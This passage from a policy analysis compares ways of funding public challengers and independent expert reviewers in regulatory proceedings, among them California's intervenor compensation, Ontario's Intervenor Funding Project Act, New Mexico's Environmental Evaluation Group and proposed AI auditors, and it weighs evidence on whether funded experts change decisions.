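The group then hires its experts, presents its evidence and waits for the California Public Utilities Commission to decide the case. The group has 60 days after the decision to submit a claim, with timesheets that divide every person's hours among the issues. A judge works out whether the group made a "substantial contribution", which generally means that the decision adopted some of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The judge also checks the hours and compares the hourly rates with market rates. The utility pays whatever the commission awards and recovers the money from its customers. There is no annual budget and no limit on what one group can receive.

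The deadlines are strict. In a proceeding about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, notices were due on 17 April 2023. One group, CGNP, filed on 8 November, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) ruled that it had to deny the group's request.

#### What the experts on Diablo Canyon stood to receive

That proceeding also shows that challengers bear the risk when payment comes after the decision. In 2023 the commission was deciding whether to keep Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant, open beyond its planned closing dates. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that has fought the plant for decades, hired seven experts, including a specialist in nuclear materials, a seismologist and a former NRC commissioner. The commission conditionally approved the extension in December 2023, and in February 2024 the group claimed $481,535 for its lawyers, experts and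 volunteers.

The judge responded almost two and a half years later, in July 2026. *Decision Granting Compensation to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* (Atamturk, 2026) proposed an award of $179,345, or 37% of the claim. The proposal had no legal effect until the commissioners voted on it.

Digby Macdonald, the materials specialist, had testified about the condition of the reactor vessel and the cost of repairing it. The group claimed 95 hours for him, and the judge allowed 25.65 at $375 an hour. If the group had hired him on ordinary terms at that rate, it would have owed him $35,625 and received $9,619, leaving it about $26,000 short. But he and the other experts had agreed to wait for their fees until the award came through, so much of the loss would fall on them.

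Atamturk made the cuts partly because much of the experts' testimony concerned nuclear safety, which is the NRC's job, and gave little information about costs, which the California commission had to consider. She thought 73 hours was too long for 11 pages of testimony, and pointed out that a larger consumer group, The Utility Reform Network (TURN), had claimed about $175,000 for the same phase. She also found that the smaller group had requested higher hourly rates than its contracts provided for. It also caused some of the delay by not supplying the evidence of hardship the commission wanted until November 2025.

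Still, the pattern of the cuts should worry anyone who plans to hire a safety expert on these terms. The group's specialist in grid reliability, a subject clearly within the scope of the case, kept 90% of his hours. The other six experts would together receive about a fifth of what the group had claimed for them. When a group hires an expert, it often cannot tell which of her points the regulator will consider relevant, let alone adopt. The judge credited the group with some influence because the final decision had used a standard for prudent management that one of the experts proposed.

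Other claimants received a larger share of what they requested. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility* (2026) awarded the group $34,836 of the $46,142 it requested, or about 75%, for a later phase of the proceeding. The commission awarded $91,665 of the $139,933 requested in another claim over the 2023 decision.

#### What a later award is worth at the start

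Suppose California's system applied to the residents' flood contention, and their hydrologist charged $20,000. Let *C* be her bill, *p* the chance that the group wins any award for her work, and *r* the share of the bill that such an award covers. The group then loses *C*(1 − *pr*) on average. With an even chance of an award and a recovery of 75%, the expected loss is $12,500. The group also has to raise the full $20,000 at the start or find a hydrologist who will wait to be paid.

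In a nuclear case *p* would be lower than in most utility cases, because the judges may refuse to admit the contention. If they refuse, they would not rule on the flood estimate, so the hydrologist could not have contributed to a ruling. A cost award therefore helps least with the work a challenger must do before the filing deadline. The prospect of an award might help a group borrow money or persuade an expert to work on credit, but mainly if the group has won awards before.

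#### Late payment and repeat recipients

State law gives the California Public Utilities Commission 75 days to decide a compensation claim. Its *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 136 claims pending on 3 August 2026, worth about $19.8 million in total. Of these, 34 had been waiting for more than a year and 11 for more than two. The oldest, from the Green Power Institute, dated from January 2023. Interest accrues on late awards from the 75th day, but a small group cannot use that interest to pay its experts while it waits.

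The long wait favours groups that can withstand it. TURN, the largest recipient, asked for $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million, or 94%, according to a newspaper article by Teri Sforza on TURN's own website. That is roughly $6 million a year. TURN presumably recovered so much in part because its 12 attorneys and five policy analysts know what the commission pays for. It accounts for about two fifths of the money on the August list, excluding a claim it shares with another group.

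A state audit in 2013 found that some groups earned 90% to 100% of their revenue from these awards, as Westbrook and colleagues report. Critics object that customers' bills support a small set of regular groups. The groups can reply that a specialist who appears in 100 cases does better work than a newcomer. Both may be right, and on Ayres and Braithwaite's theory the important question is whether a newcomer could replace a regular. California's rules make that hard because a newcomer has to finance its first cases without money from past awards.

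California's separate programme for insurance cases has drawn the same complaints. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports that Consumer Watchdog, which objected to secret wildfire models, received $1.4 million in 2025. The total included payment for 14 challenges that the insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had held up. Some of the work dated back to 2021. Lara has proposed changes to spread the money among more groups, after some stakeholders told him that a few regular participants dominated the process and could delay it.

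Several states have tried to ease the wait for payment. Westbrook and colleagues found active programmes for utility cases in 13 states, and more than half of these set the amount in advance and then pay bills as they come in. Massachusetts, which began its programme in July 2026, can pay up to 20% before the work starts if a group shows good cause and serious hardship. The survey favours such programmes, as might be expected given that two of its four main contributors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which claims awards in California. But it also reports failures. Colorado has never paid anyone under a law it has had since 1996, and Alaska has refused all three requests it has received.

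### Canada's grants for nuclear hearings

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses Canada's reactors and uranium mines, decides on grants before it hears from the groups that receive them. In 2010 Parliament gave it the power to run a participant funding programme, which began the next year. The commission recovers the cost through fees it charges the nuclear industry.

For a hearing on a reactor's licence renewal, for example, the commission announces how much money is available and when applications are due. Applicants may be residents with a direct local interest, Indigenous communities with knowledge of the land, or organisations that plan to bring in relevant expertise. Each submits a work plan and a budget. A review committee from outside the commission reads the applications and recommends who should get funding and how much, and the commission decides. Successful applicants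 sign agreements that set a maximum amount and list the expenses it can cover, which may include an expert's fees.

With such an agreement, the residents could hire their hydrologist before the deadline for written submissions, knowing how much of her bill the commission would cover. The commission would pay that amount even if her argument failed, as long as the group delivered the work it promised. But the commission may hold back money until it has the report and the receipts, so the residents might need a hydrologist who can wait a few months to be paid.

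The grants are small, typically thousands or tens of thousands of Canadian dollars per group for a hearing. That might pay for a good review of a flood study, but not for even the low-cost test of GPT-5.6 Sol, at about US$95,500. Environmental groups have also complained that late funding decisions can leave experts too little time.

A more basic limit is that the Canadian money pays for a less demanding kind of hearing. Intervenors file a written submission, usually speak for about ten minutes and answer the commissioners' questions. They do not have to get a contention admitted, and they normally cannot cross-examine the company's engineers. This makes early funding much simpler, because the commission does not have to guess which groups will be admitted. But it makes Canada's experience weak evidence on whether modest grants would be enough for an American contested hearing, where the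 expert also has to write rebuttals and prepare questions.

Finally, it is awkward for a regulator to pay its own critics. The outside committee makes this less awkward, but the commission still decides how much money to offer for each hearing.

### New York's levy on energy developers

New York's 2024 law on siting large renewable projects and power lines makes developers pay a fee when they apply to build. The fee depends on the capacity of a renewable project or the length of a line. According to Westbrook and colleagues, the money goes into a local agency account, and the state's siting office can release it before or during the proceeding. A town that has to assess a proposed wind farm can ask for a share to pay its consultants and lawyers.

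An earlier version, in a 2011 law on power plants, dealt more directly with the problem of timing. At least 90 days before applying, a developer had to publish a preliminary outline of its studies and pay $350 per megawatt, up to $200,000. When it applied, it paid another $1,000 per megawatt, up to $400,000. For a 200-megawatt wind farm, the two payments were $70,000 and $200,000. Municipalities and other local parties could apply for the money, and an examiner considered whether their plans for it would contribute to a complete record. They could spend it on experts and legal help in the proceeding, but not on a lawsuit afterwards.

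This model does more than any other here for a group that needs an expert early. The residents' hydrologist could have started while the company was still planning its flood study and could change it cheaply. By the time the application arrived, she would have known the site and the likely weak points. A wind farm of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the two fees together would have added roughly a tenth of 1% to the developer's costs.

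The model has drawbacks for anyone outside local government. Westbrook and colleagues call New York's programme the most restrictive active one in the country because it covers only siting cases. They describe the current account as a way to reimburse local agencies. A statewide group with a technical objection but no local members would have difficulty claiming funds, and where residents can apply, they may have to compete with their own town council.

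A fee based on project size can also be out of proportion to the difficulty of the case. A small project beside a wetland may need more expert work than a large one on farmland, but it brings in less money. The state's total spending varies with the applications it receives, so a local consultant who relied on this work would have an unpredictable income.

### Ontario's Intervenor Funding Project Act

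For seven years, Ontario went further than any of these programmes. In 1985 a court there ruled that a board's power to award costs did not allow it to make one party pay another in advance. The legislature responded with the Intervenor Funding Project Act of 1988, which took effect in April 1989. It applied to hearings before the Ontario Energy Board and the Environmental Assessment Board, and to hearings that combined several kinds of approval.

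A group applied to a funding panel, made up of board members who would not hear the case itself. The issues had to affect a significant part of the public and involve more than private interests. The panel then asked whether the group:

- represented a clear interest that was relevant to the case, and would help the board by representing it separately;
- lacked enough money and had tried to raise some elsewhere;
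- had a record of commitment to that interest;
- had tried to join forces with similar groups;
- had a clear plan for the money and a way to account for it.

The panel could then order the applicant for the approval to pay. It capped lawyers' fees at legal aid rates, which kept costs down but could make it hard to hire a senior lawyer. The payments could also cover consultants and expert witnesses. If the hearing board awarded costs at the end, it took these payments into account.

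Under this system, the residents would have known before the hearing whether they could afford a hydrologist, and the size of the grant could reflect the difficulty of the flood question. The test about joining forces also discouraged five groups from each hiring their own hydrologist. But preparing a funding application took work, and the party seeking approval could dispute it. On the NRC's timetable, contentions are due on day 60, so a panel would have to decide within the first week or two after the notice to be of much help.

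The largest case under the act concerned Ontario Hydro, the province's publicly owned electricity company. Around 1990 it sought approval for a 25-year plan that included new nuclear plants, and it had to pay intervenors more than C$20 million. It withdrew the plan in 1993, after its demand forecasts fell, and the board never ruled on it. To opponents of funding, this was a lot of money to spend on arguing about power stations that were never built. Supporters could answer that the sum was small compared with the tens of billions of dollars the plan involved.

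The legislature wrote the act as an experiment that would expire in 1992, then extended it to April 1996. By then Ontario had a new Progressive Conservative government, elected in June 1995 on promises to cut spending and regulation, and it let the act expire. Developers disliked paying their opponents, and many of the applicants who paid were public bodies, such as Ontario Hydro or municipalities looking for landfill sites. Because the act had an end date, the government could end the programme without the vote it would have needed to repeal a permanent law.

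The lapse is weak evidence that the model failed on its merits, but it suggests that a scheme requiring influential applicants to pay large sums needs political support that outlasts one government. The Ontario Energy Board still reimburses intervenors through cost awards, which are less expensive for applicants and leave intervenors with more of the risk.

### The 2025 bill to fund intervenors in NRC hearings

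A bill before Congress would revive the idea the NRC rejected in 1976. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 25 June 2025. It would pay individuals, community organisations and local governments that take part in licensing hearings on the public's behalf, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2025).

The U.S. Senate's *NRC Office of Public Engagement and Participation Act of 2025* (2025) would expressly override the 1992 spending ban. It would create a public participation office inside the NRC, with a director who answers to the commission as a whole. The office would explain the hearing process to newcomers and give them technical guidance, including on how to submit contentions. Congress would put money into an Intervenor Trust Fund, and the NRC could transfer money to it from its other accounts.

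Under Markey's bill, a group would file its petition to intervene along with a notice that it wanted compensation. The licensing board's judges and the new office would then consider whether taking part without payment would be a significant financial hardship, and whether the group was likely to make a substantial contribution. California instead judges the contribution afterward. Under the bill, a group that qualified would keep its money even if it lost the case.

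The grants would arrive after a group has had to pay for its first expert declaration. The bill allows money before the end of a proceeding only once the judges have admitted the group as a party, which means at least one contention has passed the admission test. On the imaginary timetable for 2027, the residents would have to file on 12 March and could not get a grant before the ruling on 18 May. The grant would pay for their hydrologist's testimony and rebuttal. The residents would have to pay for her first declaration themselves, though they might be reimbursed later. The bill does not make clear whether a group that the judges turned away could recover anything.

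There is a case for paying challengers only after their petition is admitted. Admission is a simple test of whether a group has something worth hearing, and paying everyone who files would reward weak petitions. A small early grant, just enough for an expert to read the application and write one declaration, would reduce that danger. New York's 2011 law in effect did this by paying at two stages.

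Congress.wiki's *NRC Office of Public Engagement and Participation Act of 2025*, a page on an unofficial site that tracks legislation, describes two other objections. Decisions about eligibility and grants could slow hearings, and taxpayers may think it unfair to pay intervenors whose arguments fail. Congress could also pass the bill and then put very little in the trust fund.

The bill has not advanced far enough for these points to matter much. A copy of that page from May 2026 shows no progress since the day Markey introduced it. Congress has been busier with bills to speed up licensing. In July 2026 a House subcommittee approved six nuclear bills by voice vote, including one on uncontested hearings. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) does not list intervenor funding among their subjects. Markey's bill will expire with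 the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, a supporter would have to introduce it again.

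## The case for a public advocate or independent reviewers instead

A permanent institution could employ the experts, instead of leaving each local group to hire its own. A hydrologist whom residents hire for one flood contention has to learn the site, the company's methods and the hearing rules. When the plant's licence comes up for renewal, another group may pay another hydrologist to learn the same things. Permanent staff would remember what the company promised last time, and could obtain security clearances long before a case began. The law could give them a lasting right to see the company's data. Local groups would not have to compete for grants, and no official would have to choose which groups to fund.

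These advantages matter more for AI than for reactors. The US government measures the hacking abilities of models in a classified process, and developers release new models every few months. The high-cost budget for testing GPT-5.6 Sol assumed six specialists working for four months. An office that employed six such specialists could do three studies of that size a year, although it would have to pay them even in a year without cases.

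Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, make the related argument that agencies should hire more technical experts, because most people who understand AI systems work for private companies. Those hires would help agencies check applications, but challengers want somebody who can tell an agency when its staff are wrong.

### State utility consumer advocates

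Most American states have a public advocate for utility cases, a permanent office that represents customers. When an electricity company asks the state's utility commission for higher prices, the advocate joins the case as a party. State law usually gives it that right, so it does not have to prove standing. Its accountants and engineers request the company's records, and it hires outside specialists for subjects its staff do not cover. Its lawyers cross-examine the company's witnesses and can usually go to court if the commission approves the increase.

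States appoint these advocates in different ways. The attorney general chooses Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, a legislative committee chooses Florida's, and California's governor appoints the head of its Public Advocates Office. Their funding often comes from a charge on utilities, which pass it on to customers. Advocates file their testimony publicly, except for confidential material.

A state advocate can do nearly everything a well-funded intervenor can, including oppose an approval and appeal it. But the politicians who control the advocate's budget can weaken it. In 2011, Ohio's legislature cut the budget of the state's Consumers' Counsel by about a third.

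An advocate also has to decide what the public wants. This is fairly easy in a price case, since most customers want lower bills, but it would be much harder for AI. An AI advocate could ask for a delay because a model might help criminals, ask for a faster release because the same model helps people repair software, or spend the year on discrimination in hiring tools. The head of the office would now face Judge Kaufman's problem of choosing among groups that all claim to represent the public. A group whose concern the office rejected would still need its own expert. California pays for both a public advocate and intervenors in utility cases, which suggests that its legislature did not think one office could speak for everyone.

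### The federal Office of Public Participation

In November 1978, Congress provided for an Office of Public Participation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC had recently replaced the Federal Power Commission, which had refused to pay the intervenors in *Greene County*. According to Utility Dive, FERC did not set up the office until June 2021, almost 43 years later. It did so only after Congress required it, in December 2020, to explain within 180 days how it would establish the office, according to *FERC Office of Public Participation* (Slocum, 2021).

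The office is closer to a help desk than to a public advocate. FERC's *About the Office of Public Participation* lists services such as finding documents, confirming deadlines and explaining how to comment or intervene. Its staff will not draft a group's legal filings or represent anyone against an applicant. If the residents by the river had a dispute before FERC, the office could tell them when their hydrologist's report was due, but they would have to find the hydrologist themselves.

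The 1978 law also allows FERC to pay intervenors for lawyers and expert witnesses. U.S. Congress' *16 USC 825q1* allows payment only if the case is significant, taking part without payment would be a significant financial hardship, and the intervenor contributed substantially to FERC's approval of at least part of the intervenor's position. A group therefore has to finance its own case and win at least part of it before FERC can pay, much as in California. The annual limits in U.S. Congress' *2020 US Code* (2020) authorised up to $7.1 million in total for the budget years 1978 to 1981, but FERC appears never to have paid any intervenor.

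According to testimony that FERC (2021) published, a movement to pay participants also reached the agencies for trade, food and drugs, and road safety, but it faded quickly, and Congress never adopted a general policy.

Supporters have tried to revive FERC's power to pay intervenors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues that FERC no longer needs a special grant from Congress, because a 1986 law makes it collect fees equal to all its costs. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, wants a programme without cost caps that reduces uncertainty for applicants and gives priority to marginalised communities. But the 1992 ban on paying intervenors covers proceedings funded by the energy and water spending acts, which fund FERC as well as the NRC. Congress would probably have to lift the ban before FERC could pay intervenors, wherever the money came from.

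### New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group

The federal Department of Energy planned to bury radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production in salt beds 655 metres underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, near Carlsbad, New Mexico. In 1978, the state set up a technical group, the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), to check the plans, and the group worked only on this project for 26 years. The department paid for the group but did not select its staff, control its topics or approve its reports, according to Southwest Research and Information Center, an Albuquerque advocacy group that has put the reports online.

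A 1988 law moved the EEG to a state university. By 2002 it had 17 staff, including health physicists, a geological engineer and a librarian (Allen, Silva and Channell, 2002, *Identification of Issues Relevant to the First Recertification of WIPP*). It also ran its own laboratory and monitored radiation around the site.

Congress gave the group legal rights that a hired expert would want. Section 17 of the *WIPP Land Withdrawal Act* of 1992 required the department to give it free and timely access to data on health, safety and the environment. The department also had to share preliminary reports and, where practicable, let the group attend meetings with expert panels. The group could publish its own analyses of the department's plans. In an NRC case, by contrast, an intervenor's expert usually receives the applicant's documents only after the judges have admitted a contention.

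#### What the group changed

The EEG's best example of its influence is the relocation of the planned waste area. In *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, Neill and Chaturvedi, two of the group's senior scientists, recount that in 1981 it recommended deepening an existing borehole near the planned waste rooms. At about 920 metres, the drill hit pressurised brine. On the group's advice, the department moved the waste area two kilometres south, to less disturbed rock. Neill and Chaturvedi concede that the brine seems to extend under the new location too.

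The group also objected to the container the department planned to transport the waste in. In 1986 it documented that the design did not meet federal requirements for two layers of containment. The department had argued for years that a second layer would mean smaller loads, more trips and more deaths in traffic accidents. The design the department eventually adopted carried 42 drums at a time instead of 36 and was cheaper to make.

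This is the group's own account of its successes, and other reviewers had pressed for some of the same changes. But the examples of the borehole and the container are specific enough to suggest that permanent experts can find problems a project's own engineers have missed or resisted. A local group could hardly have paid for the drilling.

The EEG could also criticise the department in a formal hearing. In March 1999 its director, Robert Neill, testified about the plant's hazardous waste permit and was cross-examined. According to Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *The Presentation by the New Mexico Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG)*, he opposed dropping a requirement to pack magnesium oxide around the waste. He also said that 58% of the drums examined for an earlier test had been wrongly certified.

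The group could not make the department follow its advice. In 2002 Allen and colleagues reported that water levels in a rock layer above the waste had been rising for 14 years and that nobody had established why. The department had planned to improve its model of that layer before regulators reconsidered the site, but then decided not to. The EEG urged it to rethink that decision.

#### How the group closed

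The department ended the EEG by cutting its budget. The group's allocation had risen to $2 million for 2002, but in April 2003 the department told it to expect $918,000, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004). After an argument, the department paid $1.6 million and let the group borrow against the next year's money to keep its staff. The next year's allocation was $1.5 million, which left the group able to operate only until the end of April 2004.

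The department blamed financial mismanagement by the EEG, according to Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*. Activists speculated that the real reason was criticism of a proposal by Senator Pete Domenici to end the state's power to inspect waste containers before burial. There is little evidence either way. But the department controlled the money, so the EEG's legal right to data did not protect the group.

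A Nevada official told the Las Vegas Sun that his state's oversight of the proposed Yucca Mountain waste site was safer because Congress funded it directly. But Nevada was suing the Department of Energy over $4 million it said it was owed for that work.

In February 2014, a badly packed drum burst underground at the New Mexico plant, which did not resume burying waste for almost three years. The EEG had spent years checking how DOE described the contents of drums, though nobody can know whether it would have caught this one. Under a 2016 settlement with the state, DOE now pays for outside reviews of the plant every three years, according to its *Third Triennial Review Final Report* (2025). An oversight section of the New Mexico Environment Department also gives technical support to public interest groups. The outside reviews are useful, but the reviewers are unlikely to know the site as well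 as people who worked on it every day.

### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The NRC has a permanent panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. NRC's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* explains that the commission recruits the members and that they work part-time. The commission pays them from its own budget. According to the NRC, they advise the commissioners independently of the agency staff. The committee gives its views only in published letters.

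In a recent presentation to the NRC, the committee argued that its work complements the staff's. The staff check compliance with the rules, while the committee looks at the whole safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a reactor is safe enough. The committee's broader review partly answers the complaint that staff reviewers look only for broken rules.

The committee's letters are public because of a dispute in 1956. That June, before Congress had given the committee any legal status, it advised the Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act and made its reports on licence applications public. Meanwhile, three labour unions, rather than the committee,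 challenged the permit and took the case to the Supreme Court, where they lost in 1961.

The NRC is now reducing the committee's work. A rule that it published on 17 November 2026 limits the committee to the reviews that the agency considers legally necessary and tells it to concentrate on issues that are "novel or noteworthy", The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. The rule follows a 2025 executive order to cut the committee to the legal minimum. The committee will lose:

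- automatic referral of licence renewals;
- its regular reviews of the agency's safety research;
- the right to recommend a new safety rule and get an answer within 90 days.

The commissioners can still ask for an extra review. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The agency expects total savings of $16.1 million before discounting. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has supported the change.

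An application like Duke's for the Oconee reactors would therefore reach the committee only if the commissioners asked for its advice. The committee would still examine the new reactor by the river. But if the company had used a familiar method to estimate flooding, the committee might not spend long on the estimate, even though it could be wrong because somebody left out the upstream dam.

The committee also has to work with the agency that appoints it. According to an NRC transcript (2026), one of the three themes in the committee's 2026 letter on lessons from recent applications was advancing the administration's goal of safe nuclear deployment. This does not show that the members have ignored a danger, but a group that doubts a reactor's safety would want its expert not to have that goal.

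A permanent institution also does not guarantee experienced staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### AI institutes, auditors and embedded evaluators

In the nine auditing regimes that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies do more of the auditing where the information is sensitive, checks are expensive, and the risks are uncertain and could hurt third parties. In aviation, a public body takes part at every stage, while private auditors check the security of radio devices under the regulator's supervision. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need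 access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check how companies are run and how well they protect their systems. The comparison does not measure how well each regime prevents harm.

The table lists the main AI reviewers that existed or that lawmakers had proposed by 2026. The two California rows are based on the bills as their sponsors wrote them in 2025.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may publish | Can it oppose an approval? |
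|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | Test results, apart from sensitive details | No formal power |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | US government | Taxpayers | Whatever officials allow; it has stopped publishing research | No formal power |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer, by agreement | Depends on the evaluator; METR has relied mainly on donations | Findings, within the limits of the agreement | No, though it may criticise |
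| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | What the law and the audit contract allow | No |
| Private certifiers under California's SB 813 | State attorney general | Presumably the developers they certify | Reports to the state | They could refuse a voluntary certificate |
| Auditors registered under California's AB 1405 | The client | The client | The client receives the report | No |

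The government institutes have the best claim to independence from developers, but they are not independent of government. If the US government negotiates a release with a company, its testing centre would find it hard to object in public. The British institute is more independent of an American decision, but it has no right to contest the release, and it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

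The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed may see more than anyone else outside the companies. Like the EEG's staff, they would be inside the project, able to review early work and raise problems while they are still easy to fix. But Congress gave the EEG a legal right to data, whereas embedded evaluators depend on a contract with the developer. The developer can refuse to renew that contract, much as the Department of Energy stopped paying the EEG.

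An audit duty like Illinois's requires the developer to buy a review. Challengers then don't have to pay for it, but the developer can choose its reviewer. The scope of the audit matters as much as who pays. An auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan may never ask whether the plan is good enough, which is what a challenger would want to ask about the line OpenAI draws between "High" and "Critical".

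Under California's SB 813, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have some protection from lawsuits over harm. A certifier could turn a developer down, which gives it more power than an ordinary auditor, but the developer could still release the model without a certificate. Certifiers might compete for business by being lenient. AB 1405, also a California bill, would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report auditors' misconduct. This could help a challenger find a competent expert or attack the credibility of a bad one, but the bill would not pay for experts.

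The European Union's scientific panel, whose members the Commission appoints, comes closest to having a formal right to object. But the AI Office decides what to do about the panel's alerts, and an alert does not trigger a hearing.

### Whether a reviewer can replace a challenger

Supporters of intervenor funding object that these reviewers have no client. The residents can ask their own hydrologist to study the upstream dam, and their lawyer can present her findings to the judges and appeal if they ignore them. A reviewer normally chooses its own questions, and it may consider the dam a minor issue or mention it only briefly deep in a long report. Even if the reviewer reaches an alarming conclusion, the regulator can often approve the project without responding to it, and the reviewer cannot appeal. A public advocate can appeal, but it may decide that the residents' complaint is not worth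 pursuing.

Supporters of independent reviewers can reply that a challenger without access cannot test much. Suppose a group had $95,500, a good lawyer and the right to a hearing on Sol, but could use only the public version of the model. Its expert could criticise the arithmetic in OpenAI's system card, but she could not tell whether the model was unable to do a task or was refusing to do it. An embedded evaluator with no right to a hearing could probably find out in a few days, so for this kind of question access is more useful than the right to appeal.

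For other questions, the right to appeal matters more. If a developer's own published results show that a model has crossed a threshold and the regulator approves it anyway, another test is unnecessary, but someone has to make the regulator explain its decision.

New Mexico's experience suggests that the two work best together. In 1981 the state's attorney general sued the Department of Energy over the waste plant. Neill and Chaturvedi report that the settlement included further geological studies that the EEG had recommended. The scientists knew which studies to ask for, and the lawsuit gave the department a strong reason to agree to them. The combination does not always succeed, since the unions in the Detroit case lost despite having an expert committee's doubts and a right to sue.

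An AI law could provide this combination without creating a large new institution. It could let an admitted challenger read an embedded evaluator's full report under a protective order and question the evaluator at the hearing, as lawyers questioned Neill in 1999. The challenger would still need an expert to understand the report and spot missing tests, but might need that expert for weeks instead of months. The law would have to override any contract that let the developer keep the evaluator from testifying. It should probably also let the challenger request particular tests, because the evaluator may have spent its time testing for deception while the challenger is worried about browsers.

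Congress could instead create a public advocate for AI with the EEG's right to data and a state utility advocate's right to appeal. This office would avoid most of the weaknesses of a reviewer without a client, but people whose priorities differed from the advocate's would still need other help. A federal regulator probably could not create one on its own, because the Comptroller General, in a 1976 opinion, did not allow even the NRC to pay for an outside public counsel.

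## Whether funded experts change decisions, and what they cost

People who argue about paying challengers disagree mainly about whether funded experts change decisions, which is a factual question. In 1976 the NRC's majority doubted that funding would add much to licensing cases, but Victor Gilinsky disagreed. Researchers cannot observe what a regulator would have decided in the same case without the paid expert, so they compare states, periods or cases, which usually differ in other ways too. The most careful comparisons concern electricity prices, because some states have a permanent consumer advocate and others do not.

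### Electricity prices in states with an advocate

When a utility asks for higher prices, the state commission decides how much profit shareholders may earn on their investment. This figure, the allowed return on equity, is partly a matter of judgement because the law prescribes no method for calculating it. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major price reviews of American electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. Over the years, 33 states had created a consumer advocate.

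Utilities choose when to ask for more money, and may avoid asking if they expect opposition. Fremeth and colleagues therefore modelled whether a review took place before estimating what the commission decided. They accounted for interest rates, state politics, the size of the utility and permanent differences between states. Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions in states without one. The average return across the whole sample was 13.5%. For an average utility, the difference was worth $7.9 million, or 3.7% of its operating income. Utilities in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review, perhaps because they controlled their costs more tightly or put off their requests.

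In 2009 a typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. If the estimate is right, an office's effect on one average utility could be worth several times its budget to customers. But customers gained only what shareholders lost. We can't tell from this result whether the lower return was more accurate, because there is no true figure to compare it with. A return that is too low can also discourage investment.

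The estimate also rests on fewer states than the number of reviews suggests. Sixteen of the 33 states already had an advocate before 1980, when the data begin. Once the analysis allows for permanent differences between states, the evidence about advocates comes mainly from the states that gained one during the period, of which there were at most 17. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that political conditions mattered more than economic ones in whether a state created an advocate. Voters who want lower bills may elect politicians who both create an advocate and appoint tougher commissioners. Fremeth and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that should influence whether a state has an advocate but affect the commission's decisions in no other way. No test can fully confirm that the factor has no other effect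 on those decisions.

An earlier analysis of the same kind of data, *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, found lower returns both in states with advocates and in states where voters elect the commissioners. Elections bring no new experts into a hearing, so political pressure can evidently lower returns even when the evidence is no better.

A case in Illinois suggests that experts have some effect of their own. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an independent witness who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commissioners remarked on the value of the group's approach and chose 10.045%. They might have had other reasons for going below their staff's figure, but the group's witness at least gave them an argument for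 doing so.

The effect on household bills is harder to judge. RMI, an energy research organisation, cites a 2013 study, apparently this one, for an average saving of $42 a year, or 3.6%, between 1990 and 2007. Only California, Tennessee and Wyoming created advocates in those years, so that figure is based on few before-and-after cases. Fremeth and colleagues also found that advocates lowered household prices relative to what businesses paid, so other customers may have paid for some of the saving.

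### The savings claimed under Proposition 103

Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure behind California's insurance hearings, lets challengers recover their costs from the insurer. In 2013 the Consumer Federation of America estimated that the measure had saved the state's drivers more than $100 billion. Consumer Watchdog claims that its own challenges have saved more than $5 billion since 2002.

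The larger figure is weak evidence about paying experts. It rests mainly on a comparison of spending on car insurance, which stayed roughly flat in California from 1989 to 2010 but rose by more than 40% nationally. Proposition 103 also made insurers get approval before raising rates and changed how they price policies. In August 1988, three months before the vote, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* that accident victims could not sue the other driver's insurer over unfair handling of their claims. The ruling reduced insurers' costs whether or not anyone contested their rates.

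Consumer Watchdog's own figure is more relevant, but in it the group takes credit for the difference between what insurers requested and what they received. The insurance department's actuaries would have cut some of the requests anyway. An insurer that expects a challenge may also ask for more than it needs, which makes the cut look larger. To work out the group's contribution, we would need to know what the actuaries planned to recommend before they read the group's evidence.

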